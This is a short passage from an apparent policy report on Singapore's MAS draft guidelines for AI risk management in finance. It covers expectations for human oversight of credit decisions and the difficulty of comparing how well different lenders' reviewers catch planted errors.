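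Singapore may come closer to requiring tests. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* reports that MAS's draft guidelines of November 2025 expected financial institutions to review their oversight controls regularly and to give the people concerned the capabilities and authority they need. Bird & Bird's *MAS Consults on Proposed Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* says the draft would hold credit decisions to stricter standards for human oversight and testing than lower-impact uses. The final guidelines, due to take effect in October 2027, are not binding law, but Hogan Lovells expects MAS to look at AI governance in routine inspections. An inspector could then ask a lender how it knows that its reviewers notice errors.

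Lenders' results will be hard to compare. One lender's reviewers may catch 60% of planted mistakes and another's 40% only because the first lender planted easier ones. The EDPS has called for standard metrics of how well oversight performs, but none of the texts in the table supplies them. A supervisor could start by giving the same 200 test files to reviewers at several lenders.
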